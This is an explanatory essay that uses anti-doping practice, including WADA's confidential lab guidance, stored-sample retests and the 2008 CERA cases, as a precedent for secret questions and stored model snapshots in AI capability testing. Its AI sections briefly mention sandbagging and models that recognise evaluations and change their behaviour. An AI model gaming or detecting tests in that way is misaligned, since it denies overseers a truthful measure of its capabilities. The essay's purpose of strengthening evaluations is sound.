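# Secret detection methods and stored samples in anti-doping, as a precedent for testing AI models

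## How doping controls work and why they are compared with AI testing

Doping controls are tests of athletes' urine and blood that sports bodies use to detect banned substances and methods. A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as growing a dangerous virus. In both fields, publishing how a test works lets those who want to pass it prepare, but keeping it secret makes it hard for outsiders to check that the test is sound.

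An athlete who knows how long a drug stays detectable can stop taking it in time to pass a test. An AI model may even be prepared for a test by accident, because developers train models on a large part of the internet, which includes published test questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI testing, describes a 2023 trial in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave OpenAI's GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems only if they had appeared on the site before 5 September 2021, most likely because its training data included them.

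Secrecy also has a drawback, because readers of a model report that omits test details have to take its scores largely on trust. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 with a checklist for describing chemical and biological tests. None of the three reports gave an example question from its benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers score their models. None gave full details of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do.

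### The institutions of anti-doping

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the World Anti-Doping Code, the common rulebook for anti-doping. A world conference in Copenhagen approved the first edition in 2003, according to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, and WADA has revised the Code several times since. The 2021 edition applies until the 2027 edition replaces it on 1 January 2027. International Standards under the Code cover particular jobs, such as collecting samples or running a laboratory, and Technical Documents and Technical Letters add mandatory detail. WADA publishes all of these, but it also gives laboratories some confidential guidance in Technical Notes.

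The Prohibited List names the banned substances and methods, either individually or by category (such as "anabolic agents"). The 2027 edition of WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code* requires a new version of the List at least once a year. To list a substance, WADA must normally find that it meets two of three criteria: it can enhance performance, it endangers health, or its use violates the "spirit of sport". A substance that can mask the use of others also qualifies. Athletes cannot contest these decisions, so they cannot argue at a hearing about a positive test that the drug should not have been on the List.

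Anti-doping organisations collect samples and bring cases. They include the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the international federations, the national anti-doping agencies and WADA itself. Some delegate the practical work to the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for others. The ITA says it supported more than 80 international sport organisations in 2025. For World Aquatics, the federation for swimming and other water sports, it collected 5,345 samples from 1,786 athletes that year, about three-quarters of them outside competition. An organisation that delegates its testing remains responsible for it under the Code.

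WADA accredits laboratories to analyse samples and approves others for particular purposes. WADA (2020) counted 344,177 samples worldwide in 2018. Of these, 4,896 (1.42 per cent) led to an adverse finding, which means a laboratory reported that the sample contained a prohibited substance or showed use of a prohibited method. Appeals in doping cases can go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), an international tribunal in Lausanne.

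### The path of a urine sample

*Figuring out the Doping Control Process*, a short guide from FISU, the international university sports federation, explains that an anti-doping organisation may pick athletes because of a result, pick them at random, or target them for a specific reason such as a tip-off. The ITA (2025) says in its guidance for athletes that most testing is targeted and that it works best without advance notice. Athletes who refuse a test after a doping control officer has notified them can be banned for up to four years.

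A member of the collection staff watches the urine leave the athlete's body to guard against substitution. At least 60 millilitres go into the A sample bottle and 30 into the B sample bottle. The athlete seals the bottles and the officer checks the seals. The athlete lists recent medicines and supplements on a form, and may also use it to record any complaint about the procedure. The bottles then travel to the laboratory under a code number instead of the athlete's name, and a chain-of-custody record shows who held them, where and when.

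The laboratory first screens a small portion of the A sample for signs of many substances. It usually uses a chromatograph, which separates the compounds in the urine, joined to a mass spectrometer, which identifies them by the masses of their molecules and fragments. Large molecules such as protein hormones often call for other techniques, such as antibodies that bind to the target. A suspicious result is only presumptive. Under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027, the laboratory must then take a fresh portion of the A sample and run a confirmation procedure that is at least as good as the screen at telling the target apart from everything else in the urine. Where possible, it should also extract the sample differently or use another analytical method.

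For some drugs, the laboratory may ask before confirming a result whether the athlete has a therapeutic use exemption, which is permission to take a prohibited substance for a medical condition. Two certifying scientists independently review the confirmed result before the laboratory reports an adverse finding. If the confirmation was done properly, a flaw in the screening test does not invalidate the finding.

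The athlete can then ask for analysis of the B sample or waive it, and the anti-doping organisation can order it either way. The same laboratory normally analyses the sample, within 30 days if possible. The athlete and up to two representatives have the right to watch staff open the bottle, take portions and reseal it. If nobody comes, an independent witness watches instead. The athlete or a representative may watch other steps if the laboratory director approves, but only the laboratory may interpret the data. The athlete can obtain a documentation package containing the data and the laboratory's conclusions.

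If the B sample does not confirm the A result, the test counts as negative. WADA says the A result may still have been right, for example because the substance broke down in storage, and requires the laboratory to investigate the discrepancy. The B sample guards well against a swapped bottle, a broken seal or a one-time error in the analysis. It is a weaker check on the method itself, because the same laboratory usually repeats the analysis on the same principles. An athlete who thinks the method is unsound therefore needs a hearing to challenge it.

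After an adverse finding, the anti-doping organisation notifies the athlete and manages the case. It must impose a provisional suspension unless the rules class the substance as more likely to have entered the body for reasons other than performance. The athlete may accept the consequences or contest the charge before a hearing panel, and either side may appeal. An adverse finding becomes a rule violation only when the athlete has accepted the breach or a hearing body has established it. Most samples test negative, and the organisation may discard them or keep them for up to ten years so that it can analyse them again, which is called a retest.

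### What the laboratory must measure and the panel must believe

For most prohibited substances, known as non-threshold substances, any reported quantity in a sample is a violation. One example is a synthetic steroid that the body cannot make. WADA sets a minimum reporting level for some of these substances and may tell laboratories not to report findings below it, but an athlete cannot avoid a violation by arguing that the true concentration was just under that level.

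Threshold substances must also be measured, because the body may produce them naturally, as it does growth hormone, or the rules may allow some medical use, as with certain asthma drugs that athletes may inhale up to a maximum dose. The laboratory measures three portions of the A sample and reports an adverse finding if their mean exceeds the decision limit. That limit allows for measurement uncertainty, so a result above it means, with at least 95 per cent statistical confidence, that the true level exceeds the permitted threshold. For naturally occurring substances, the thresholds come from statistics on reference populations and already include this margin, so the decision limit equals the threshold. A laboratory can also report an adverse finding, whatever the level, by showing that the substance came from outside the body.

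The rules for the B sample make the same distinction. A naturally occurring threshold substance must exceed the decision limit again in the B bottle, unless the laboratory proves it came from outside the body. For any other substance, the laboratory only has to find it there. Laboratories may not apply a lowered decision limit to samples collected before it took effect, but a change in the athlete's favour applies as soon as WADA publishes it.

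In a hearing on such a finding, athletes answer for whatever is in their bodies, a principle known as strict liability. The anti-doping organisation does not have to show that the athlete meant to dope or was careless, because fault affects only the sanction. It must establish the violation to the "comfortable satisfaction" of the panel, which takes into account how serious the allegation is. WADA places this standard above a balance of probability (more likely than not) and below proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the usual test in criminal trials, and likens it to the standard most countries apply to professional misconduct. When the burden falls on the athlete, a balance of probability is generally enough.

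The burden of proof often falls on the athlete. The Code presumes that a method is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after consulting the relevant scientific community or if it has been peer reviewed. It also presumes that accredited laboratories followed the laboratory standard. An athlete can rebut either presumption, but doing so takes knowledge of the method, which confidentiality restricts.

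### Dangerous capability assessments of AI models

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for assessing dangerous capabilities, defines such a capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. Whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, where the model is in use and any filters on its output. Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these assessments. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests; red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help; and human uplift trials, which measure how much a model adds to what people can do. One automated test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists on practical laboratory skills. Such tests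 are easy to repeat but don't imitate the back-and-forth of real misuse well. One way to analyse the results, described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, is to check whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology than an older one that its developer judged safe enough to release. Another approach is to test for the specific abilities that experts believe would remove a bottleneck for an attacker.

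Testers withhold some questions for two reasons. The first is that a question about a dangerous procedure can reveal hazardous information. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends printing one example question per benchmark, with details such as the name of the virus blacked out. The second is contamination, the leak of test material into training data. According to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), a model might recognise any benchmark because it trained on the questions or can infer them from other data. Developers do not always disclose how much the test and training data overlap. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an analysis in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report of this overlap. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) accordingly uses private chemical and biological tests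 alongside public ones, and some of the private tests cover workflows that map directly onto harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them.

Withholding questions does not guarantee a better test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks with different mixtures of public and private questions. When all the questions were private, the gap used to measure gaming shrank unevenly across benchmarks and grew on three of them. The private versions in the simulation also weighted skills slightly wrongly, so a benchmark meant to test medical reasoning rewarded models strong at reasoning in general. The simulation does not show whether any real benchmark has this fault, but people who cannot see the questions would have trouble noticing it.

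### Why sport is a useful comparison

AI researchers already borrow from other fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, draws lessons from financial auditing and from penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a computer system to find its weak points. Anti-doping adds long experience with tests that stay partly secret from people who have a strong reason to beat them and who can challenge the result before a tribunal. In AI, either the developer or the model may undermine a test. A developer may sandbag, which means deliberately understating what a model can do, for instance to avoid regulation. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific review, notes that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

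Anti-doping uses two practices that bear on this problem, undisclosed methods and stored samples, and either can be used without the other. A laboratory can run a confidential test on fresh urine and throw the rest away. It can also apply a fully published method to urine collected years ago, before the method existed, so the athlete could not have prepared for it. AI testers can likewise keep their questions secret without storing any models, or use public questions on a model snapshot, a stored copy of a model that they can run again later.

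The choice between them matters because secret questions become less useful once they have been used. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes an ideal in which testers put the same undisclosed questions to all eligible models at once and then discard them. Models tested in different rounds then get different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare. If testers had snapshots of the older models, they could give those models the new questions too.

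## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

To stop people preparing for a test, a testing body can keep four things secret: the rule (what it forbids), the method (how it detects a breach, including any test questions or laboratory methods), the timing (when it starts using a method or carries out a test) and the target (whom it tests and why). Anti-doping publishes its rules and much of the science behind its methods, but keeps some working details secret, along with timing and targets. It relies most heavily on athletes not knowing when a new method will start or when a doping control officer will arrive.

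### Rules that anyone can read

WADA publishes the Prohibited List and gives notice of changes because athletes could not knowingly obey a secret rule, and a hearing panel could hardly justify punishing them for breaking one. The drawback is that a secret rule would be harder to evade, since nobody could design a drug to fall just outside it. In 2014 WADA banned xenon and argon after hearing that athletes were inhaling xenon to stimulate red blood cell growth. The ban began on 1 September, after a required three-month notice period, according to the International Weightlifting Federation's notice *Amended 2014 Prohibited List in force September 1* (2014).

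WADA can ban a substance before a test for it exists. BBC News reported in *Wada brings in ban on xenon and argon, but has no test* that no valid test for the two gases was ready when the ban began. Anyone using xenon could therefore learn that it was banned and that laboratories could not yet reliably detect it. Retesting stored samples reduces this drawback.

The List also bans some substances without naming them. The section that covers xenon extends to substances with a similar chemical structure or biological effect. Olivier Rabin, then WADA's science director, told BBC News that any other gas that worked in the same way was already prohibited. This wording has some of the benefit of a secret rule, since a chemist cannot escape the ban by slightly altering a named drug. But athletes must sometimes judge for themselves whether an unnamed substance is banned. WADA said it had named xenon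 and argon for legal clarity.

Every document that binds the laboratories is public. WADA's 2027 laboratory standard describes the same four kinds of supporting document as the 2021 edition.

| Document | Content | Who can read it | Must laboratories follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard for Laboratories | Requirements for accreditation, analysis and reporting | Anyone | Yes |
| Technical Documents | Comprehensive instructions on analysis or procedure | Anyone | Yes |
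| Technical Letters | Instructions on particular substances, methods or procedures, issued as needed | Anyone | Yes |
| Laboratory Guidelines | Guidance on newly approved methods | Anyone | No |
| Technical Notes | Detailed guidance on carrying out particular methods | Laboratories, and accreditation assessors on request | No |

WADA normally consults laboratories and other interested parties on new Technical Documents and Technical Letters before its Executive Committee approves them. A laboratory that fails to adopt one in time can lose permission to run the relevant test, or lose its accreditation entirely.

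Publishing these instructions protects innocent athletes but can also help guilty ones. Technical Letter 26, for example, sets a minimum reporting level for clomifene, a prohibited anti-oestrogen. WADA explains that farmers may give the drug to hens to increase egg production, so athletes can consume it unknowingly when they eat eggs or poultry. An athlete who uses clomifene deliberately can read the same letter and try to stay below the reporting level.

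The public documents also limit the effect of the confidential ones. Under WADA's 2027 standard, a laboratory can show that it followed proper procedure by showing that it complied with the standard and with the Technical Documents and Technical Letters in force at the time. It does not have to show that it followed the Technical Notes, which are confidential. A laboratory therefore cannot hold an athlete to a secret requirement, but an athlete who learned that the laboratory had departed from a Technical Note would probably not have a defence based on that alone.

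### Methods that stay partly confidential

WADA does not consult outsiders on Technical Notes, which its Laboratory Expert Advisory Group approves. Laboratories may show printed copies, in confidence, to assessors from the bodies that accredit them under the general international standard for testing laboratories. The Notes are optional, but they may still influence daily work considerably. WADA encourages laboratories to follow them as far as possible and says that laboratories departing from recommended practice should consider taking action.

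The article on Technical Notes gives no reason for the confidentiality, but the laboratory code of ethics suggests that it is meant to keep athletes from avoiding detection. The code is Article 8 of the 2027 standard and was Annex A in the 2021 edition, according to WADA's comparison of the two. Article 8.5 forbids laboratory employees and consultants to give athletes or their support staff information about a test method that could help them avoid detection. Employees and consultants also may not advise anyone on how to mask a drug or change how the body breaks it down or excretes it. They may not explain detection windows, the periods during which a drug remains detectable, to help an athlete avoid giving a representative sample. Employees must also protect whatever WADA tells them in confidence, which includes the Technical Notes. A breach can lead to the loss of the laboratory's accreditation,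 the employee's dismissal and criminal charges.

A comment on the article adds that staff may still publish and present scientific research and give general educational talks, including to athletes. WADA requires each accredited laboratory to publish at least one peer-reviewed paper every two years and contribute to an anti-doping conference every year. Athletes and their suppliers can also read published research, such as a paper by Göschl, Angelis, Tsivou and Gmeiner in the proceedings volume *Recent Advances in Doping Analysis* (2025) on detecting a breakdown product of the steroid stanozolol in the urine of people who had taken it.

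The code of ethics therefore does little to keep the principle of a method secret. It mainly stops laboratory staff from using their knowledge to advise a particular athlete, for example on how many days before a race to stop taking a drug. A published paper need not reveal which laboratories use the method, when they started or whose samples they test with it.

Laboratories and WADA share news of a new drug more discreetly. A laboratory that learns of one must tell WADA within 60 days through a secure channel, and WADA must notify all laboratories as soon as it learns that athletes are using the drug. This gives laboratories a chance to start looking for the drug before its users realise that anyone has noticed.

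Much of the burden of keeping methods confidential falls on the accused athlete. Laboratory experts can read the Technical Notes and may testify at the request of an anti-doping organisation or hearing body, but WADA forbids laboratories to provide expert testimony directly to athletes or their lawyers. Although the code requires laboratory witnesses to be independent and scientifically sound, an expert hired by the athlete has to work without the Notes.

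### Testing the laboratories with disguised samples

Since outsiders cannot examine all the guidance that laboratories use, they depend on others to check that the laboratories get the right answers. WADA does this partly through its External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS), in which it sends laboratories "proficiency samples" of urine and blood whose contents it already knows. *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* (Meija and Barroso, 2023) describes three rounds a year of five "blind" samples, which the laboratory knows are proficiency samples but whose contents it does not know. An anti-doping organisation also delivers five "double-blind" samples a year, which the laboratory cannot distinguish from athletes' samples.

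The double-blind samples are the stronger check, because staff cannot take special care over them. Laboratories in effect face the same kind of surprise testing as athletes. WADA can also inspect a laboratory without notice and take stored samples for another laboratory to analyse.

WADA's expert group must recommend restricting or suspending a laboratory that reports two unrelated false adverse findings on proficiency samples within 12 months, or that misses three prohibited substances or methods for unrelated reasons. The limit is thus stricter for errors that could harm an innocent athlete. If a false finding has had consequences for an athlete, the laboratory must immediately stop the affected testing.

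Athletes generally cannot see how a laboratory performed on proficiency tests. The 2027 standard bars third parties from demanding this EQAS data, on the ground that WADA and the accreditation bodies already monitor laboratories. A laboratory also need not produce validation records for a method covered by its accreditation. These rules prevent defence lawyers from searching years of records for any imperfection, but they may also hide relevant evidence. A laboratory could make one false finding on a proficiency sample and keep its accreditation, and an athlete accused using the same method would have no right to know.

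The value of this monitoring depends on how strictly WADA judges the results. Meija and Barroso report that in the first round of 2023, none of 1,350 measurements had a score three or more standard deviations from the expected value. If the scores had followed a normal distribution, about four would have been that far out. WADA was judging deviations against the largest measurement uncertainty its rules allowed, instead of the actual variation between laboratories. For one steroid, a new statistical model detected significant bias in four laboratories, only two of which a conventional analysis had flagged. Meija, Possolo and colleagues have since published the new approach in *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA* (2024). Outsiders can therefore examine how WADA evaluates laboratories, even though they cannot obtain the individual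 results.

### When a new method comes into use

Testers can surprise athletes by keeping secret when they will start using a method, even if the method itself is known. Once the first cases are public, testers can disclose everything about the method without losing what they gained from the surprise. But each method can surprise athletes only once, and a test can't deter athletes who don't know about it.

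WADA's 2027 standard makes it hard to predict when a laboratory will start applying a new Technical Document. Each document's effective date is only a deadline. Laboratories may start as soon as WADA has published the document and they have added its requirements to their own procedures, though they must wait before applying a lowered limit. Readers of the document therefore can't tell which laboratories have already started.

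Laboratories can make some changes to their testing without publishing them. A laboratory with sufficiently flexible accreditation can add a new substance to an existing method without asking its accreditation body. It may also run, at its own expense, tests that the anti-doping organisation did not order, if enough of the sample remains for later analysis. A method that is new to anti-doping needs WADA's approval first, but WADA may base its approval on expert consultation or trials between laboratories instead of a published paper. AIMS, an alliance of sports federations, says WADA may send selected laboratories new reference materials through the EQAS to help them adopt a procedure promptly.

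In exceptional cases, a laboratory may screen samples with a validated method that its accreditation does not yet cover, once it has informed WADA. If WADA has not yet decided how to confirm the results, the laboratory keeps the suspicious samples until it does. The method does not automatically receive the usual presumption of validity, and the laboratory may have to produce validation records or EQAS data to support a finding. Athletes are therefore more likely to see the evidence for a less established method.

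WADA's officials have said little in public about why they withhold starting dates. When BBC News asked whether the xenon test would be in place by the end of 2014, Rabin replied, "I cannot give you a specific date, we usually do not". His reply suggests that WADA generally withholds dates, but it is weak evidence that WADA meant to surprise athletes, because the test was unfinished. Rabin said WADA still had to make it robust enough for a court to accept.

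It is also difficult to show that WADA has held back a finished method. The best-known surprise is the test for the blood-boosting drug CERA at the 2008 Tour de France. Two later announcements are more ambiguous. In October 2020, Sky Sports' *WADA develops new method to detect 'substitute' urine samples* (2020) reported on a way of catching athletes who had used someone else's clean urine. WADA had developed it during an investigation into weightlifting and was now extending it to other sports. The investigation gave WADA an obvious reason to stay quiet, but the sequence of events does not prove that secrecy was the motive. WADA (2019) also publicised a new method for finding testosterone in blood serum after CAS had ruled against two Ukrainian athletes, Olesia Povh and Olha Zemliak, but that timing does not show that the method was secret beforehand.

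WADA has also publicized a new test before using it. Jamaica Observer's *Anti-doping chiefs unveil new weapon to fight cheats* (2012) reported that days before the 2012 London Olympics, WADA's director general, David Howman, confirmed that laboratories would use a new test for human growth hormone at the Games. Athletes had plenty of warning of such a test. According to Sports Illustrated's *New HGH test in place for Olympics* (2012), scientists had been developing it since the late 1990s and had hoped to use it at the Sydney Games in 2000. WADA approved it only weeks before London.

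The test still caught two athletes at the London Paralympics within weeks of its introduction, according to REF's *A new anti-doping test to detect Growth Hormone misuse in sport*, an account of the University of Southampton's research for a British assessment of universities. This shows that an announced test can catch people, but not how many others the announcement deterred or how many an unannounced test would have caught.

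### Whom to test, and why

Secret targeting makes it risky for any athlete to assume they won't be tested. It matters most for athletes in a registered testing pool, whom an international federation or national agency considers the highest priority. They must state in advance where they will be each day, and the organisation must plan to test them at least three times a year outside competition. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing* requires the organisation to tell athletes that they are in the pool, but not to tell them or anyone else why.

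The general risk factors are public, and include sudden improvement, last-minute changes of location, withdrawal from an expected competition, and association with a coach or doctor who has been involved in doping. Athletes can use these to guess what might attract attention, but not what information the organisation holds or when it will act. Only people who strictly need to know may learn in advance whom it has selected for a test. A national federation is not allowed to demand advance notice so that it can send a representative.

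An organisation could harass one athlete or spare another without outsiders noticing, so WADA bars people with a conflict of interest from selecting athletes and requires organisations to record the criteria for their pools. It can review those criteria and the names of the athletes included and left out at any time, and it can order changes.

An athlete may not refuse a test on the ground that the organisation did not follow its own selection criteria. The reason for the selection also does not affect whether the sample contains a prohibited substance. Athletes can therefore contest a laboratory's finding without knowing why the organisation chose them.

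## Introducing a test without warning: CERA at the 2008 Tour de France

### A drug with a reputation for being undetectable

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Extra red cells carry more oxygen to the muscles, so some endurance athletes inject the synthetic versions that doctors prescribe for anaemia. One of these is CERA (continuous erythropoietin receptor activator), which the Swiss company Roche sells as Mircera. The European Union approved Mircera in July 2007.

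CERA consists of synthetic EPO joined to a long chain of polyethylene glycol (PEG). According to German Sport University Cologne's glossary entry *CERA (Mircera®)*, the chain weighs about 30 kilodaltons, roughly as much as EPO itself. The body clears the enlarged molecule slowly. The amount in the blood takes about 133 hours to halve, compared with 4 to 12 hours for unmodified EPO. Both patients and doping athletes therefore need fewer injections.

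Testers mostly collected urine, and the kidneys hold back large molecules such as CERA, so a rumour spread that urine tests could not detect it. Cyclingnews' *Piepoli and Schumacher Tour de France samples positive for CERA* suggested that some riders relied on this rumour. That is a guess about their thinking, but it would explain why they took a drug that stays in the blood for weeks.

The rumour was partly right. For *Preliminary excretion study of CERA in human urine and serums* (2010), Zhang, He and colleagues gave two volunteers a single 50-microgram injection. CERA appeared in their urine only erratically and for no more than about five days, while the level in their blood stayed above the usual limit for a positive test for at least 24 days. *CERA Detection and Stability in Blood Versus Urine* (Salamin, Chappuis and colleagues, 2025) describes an athlete who gave both blood and urine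 on three occasions, two weeks apart. All three blood samples contained CERA, but none of the urine samples tested positive.

The rumour left out the effect of racing. Hard exercise makes the kidneys let more protein into the urine, and CERA is a protein. *Relative mobility values for the discrimination of endogenous and recombinant EPO* (Kohler, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on one volunteer, who was injected with CERA and gave urine samples about three days later, before and after hard cycling. The sample taken after cycling contained more CERA. One volunteer is weak evidence, but the Tour samples showed the same pattern, with CERA clearest in urine that contained a lot of protein.

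### Roche's help and the "secret molecule"

Roche, the manufacturer of CERA, began working with WADA in 2004, while the drug was still in clinical trials. Claudia Schmitt, a Roche spokeswoman, said in Cyclingnews' *Manufacturer helped WADA with CERA test* that WADA suspected athletes would misuse the drug, and that the company responded by sending data and samples. Roche also supplied reagents, the chemicals and antibodies needed to run a test.

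Roche did not put a secret molecule into CERA to help laboratories find it, but a rumor that it had done so spread in July 2008, after the Italian rider Riccardo Riccò tested positive at the Tour. WADA's president, John Fahey, appeared to say the same in an interview with Australia's national broadcaster. In BikeRadar's *Tour update*, a WADA spokesman denied that anyone had inserted a marker, and Roche confirmed that it had added nothing to help detection. BikeRadar suggested that the confusion came from descriptions of the PEG chain, which Roche had attached to make the drug last longer in patients and which happened to make CERA easy to tell apart from natural EPO.

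### How the two tests work

The urine test uses isoelectric focusing, which separates proteins by their electrical charge. A protein's charge depends on the acidity around it. Laboratory staff place the sample in a gel whose acidity changes gradually along its length, and apply an electric field. Each protein moves through the gel until it reaches the point where its charge is zero. Natural and synthetic EPO carry different sugars, which give them different charges, so they form bands in different places.

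Urine contains very little EPO, so the laboratory first has to concentrate the sample. Françoise Lasne, who helped develop the test at the French Anti-Doping Agency (AFLD), explained the steps to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in a case brought by another Italian cyclist, Davide Rebellin. According to *TAS 2009/A/2018 Davide Rebellin c. CIO*, an antibody captures all the EPO in the sample, the gel separates its different forms, and a second antibody makes the bands visible. The IOC had approved the method for urine in August 2000. Lasne's laboratory later extended it to blood, which contains more CERA but also many more proteins that the laboratory must remove.

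The other test, an enzyme-linked immunosorbent assay (ELISA), works on blood serum and can screen many samples quickly. Martial Saugy, director of the Swiss anti-doping laboratory in Lausanne, told CAS that one antibody captures every form of EPO and another, supplied by Roche, binds to the PEG chain. An enzyme then produces a signal whose strength shows how much CERA the sample contains.

The Lausanne laboratory validated the ELISA with Roche scientists. In *How to detect blood doping with subcutaneous or intravenous injection of C.E.R.A* (2009), Lamon, Giraud and colleagues gave six healthy men aged 20 to 28 a single 200-microgram injection, three under the skin and three into a vein, and took blood at intervals for up to 27 days. They also tested 140 CERA-free serum samples to see how high a reading an innocent person might produce.

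The highest reading from the clean samples was 37 picograms per millilitre (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), and the researchers set the limit for a positive result at 100. At that limit, the test produced no false positives and detected CERA in 80 per cent of the samples taken from the treated men over four weeks. Halving the limit would have raised the detection rate only to 82 per cent.

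These figures come from a small study. Finding no false positives in 140 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent, or 20 false alarms in 1,000 clean samples. The large gap between 37 and 100 suggests the real rate is much lower. The laboratory also did not rely on the ELISA alone. The same group's *A high-throughput test to detect C.E.R.A. doping in blood* (2009) proposed that laboratories screen with the ELISA and then confirm positives by isoelectric focusing, which identifies CERA in a different way.

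The detection window ranged from 16 to more than 27 days after an injection under the skin. Among the men injected into a vein, one was clear after 8 days, while another still had detectable CERA after 27. Neither the route of injection nor any measured physical trait explained the difference. Even an athlete who had the published figures could therefore not use the average to work out a safe date to stop taking the drug.

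### From one positive urine sample to four cases

The French agency ran the doping controls at the 2008 Tour. It took blood from every rider before the start and chose those with unusual values, including Riccò, for extra tests. He gave a urine sample on 8 July, after a time trial in Cholet, and the laboratory reported CERA in it on 17 July. By then he had won two stages. He and his whole team, Saunier Duval, left the race.

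The announcement surprised even specialists such as Michel Audran, an expert on blood doping who advised the International Cycling Union (UCI). Within minutes of the news, Audran told a journalist that laboratories could see CERA in a sample but had no validated test for declaring an athlete positive (Friebe, 2008, *Doping expert stunned by Riccò news*). WADA's spokesman said the same day that laboratories could already detect CERA.

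Both statements had some basis. Isoelectric focusing was an established test for EPO in urine, and CERA formed a recognisable pattern on the gel. But WADA had no technical criteria written with CERA in mind until 2009. Weislo (2008) wrote in *Riccò gets two years* that the French agency had developed its test "clandestinely". Scientists had published the underlying method years earlier, but riders could not have known that the laboratory had learned to recognise CERA with it and was prepared to report a positive.

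The urine tests exposed only Riccò. Other riders' samples showed faint traces that the laboratory considered suspicious but could not confirm. The agency still had blood from the same riders stored in Lausanne and decided to test it for CERA. On 15 September it wrote to the Lausanne laboratory asking it to analyse Riccò's blood. Two days later the agency's president, Pierre Bordry, announced that it would retest the blood of all the riders whose urine had looked suspicious.

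Many people expected results during the world championships later that month, but Bordry postponed the results. Cycling Weekly quoted him as wanting to "surround the process with great scientific and legal security", because nobody had used the test before. The French laboratory had fought long legal battles over earlier positives. It completed its internal validation of isoelectric focusing for blood on 25 September, and the first results followed on 3 October.

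The delay let rumours about as many as 14 well-known riders circulate for weeks, and Stefan Schumacher, a German rider who later tested positive, signed for a new team in the meantime. But rushing the results would have risked more. If a panel had thrown out the first case because the laboratory had not validated its method, athletes could have used that decision against every later case. CAS later accepted the test, partly because the laboratory had finished validating it before analysing the disputed samples.

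The agency's published decisions omit the riders' names, but the dates and other details match the known cases. AFLD's *Decision n° 2008-73 du 18 decembre 2008* (2008) matches Riccò's case, and *Decision n° 2008-74 du 18 decembre 2008* (2008) matches that of the Austrian Bernhard Kohl. A decision by AFLD (2009) gives the dates for Schumacher, and Cyclingnews reported those for Riccò's teammate Leonardo Piepoli.

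| Rider | Sample | Taken in 2008 | Positive result in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccardo Riccò | Urine | 8 and 13 July | 17 and 21 July |
| Riccardo Riccò | Stored blood | 4 and 15 July | 3 October |
| Leonardo Piepoli | Stored blood | 4 and 15 July | Announced 6 October |
| Stefan Schumacher | Stored blood | 3 and 15 July | 3 October |
| Bernhard Kohl | Stored blood | 3 and 15 July | 10 October |

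Testers had taken all eight blood samples before Riccò's case became public on 17 July, so the four riders could not have changed their behaviour in response to it. Keeping the blood test secret until October would therefore have made no difference to these cases. Both samples from each rider, taken about 12 days apart, contained CERA, which a single laboratory mix-up could hardly have caused in all four cases.

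Riccò first denied using CERA but later confessed and named the doctor who had supplied it. The Italian Olympic committee banned him for two years, and CAS reduced the ban to 20 months. Kohl also admitted using CERA. Schumacher, who had won both of the Tour's individual time trials, denied doping.

### Retesting blood from the Beijing Olympics

In the week after the first blood results, the IOC said it would use the new tests on samples from the Beijing Olympics, held that August. Rebellin, for example, had given blood in Beijing on 5 August and won silver in the road race four days later. The Beijing laboratory tested his blood for growth hormone, found none, and kept the rest.

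In October 2008 the Beijing laboratory sent the samples from the Games to Lausanne for storage. The IOC decided in January 2009 to look for CERA, and the Lausanne laboratory screened the A samples with the ELISA between 11 and 17 February. It sent those that tested positive, with their sealed B samples, to the French laboratory, which used isoelectric focusing. That laboratory confirmed CERA in Rebellin's A sample on 24 April. It opened his B sample on 28 May in front of his representative and found CERA in that too. The IOC took away his medal in November, 15 months after the race.

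Because two laboratories were used, a positive had to be confirmed by two methods and two sets of staff. The German Sport University reports five positive findings in total. Cycling Weekly's *CERA* names Rebellin and Schumacher among the athletes. The second stage could also clear people. Rebellin's lawyers cited another athlete, Yudelquis Contreras, whose A sample had tested positive but whose B sample had not, and argued that this revealed a serious risk of false positives. The mismatch does not establish which result was right.

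These retests used samples that had already been collected, and they needed no new rule because EPO was already on the Prohibited List. The ELISA requires blood, however. If the Beijing organisers had collected only urine, the retests would have had to rely on isoelectric focusing, which might have missed most of the cases, as it had at the Tour. The IOC tested Beijing samples again in 2016 with still newer methods.

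### Were the testers ahead?

WADA and the UCI presented the CERA cases as proof that testers had overtaken dopers. In Weislo's *WADA ahead of the curve with Mircera*, WADA's spokesman said the agency had received the molecule "well in advance". Jonathan Vaughters, who managed a rival team, compared the achievement to having an EPO test in 1990. That was only a slight exaggeration. The IOC banned EPO in 1990 but did not approve a urine test for it until 2000, whereas the first CERA positive came within a year of CERA's approval as a drug.

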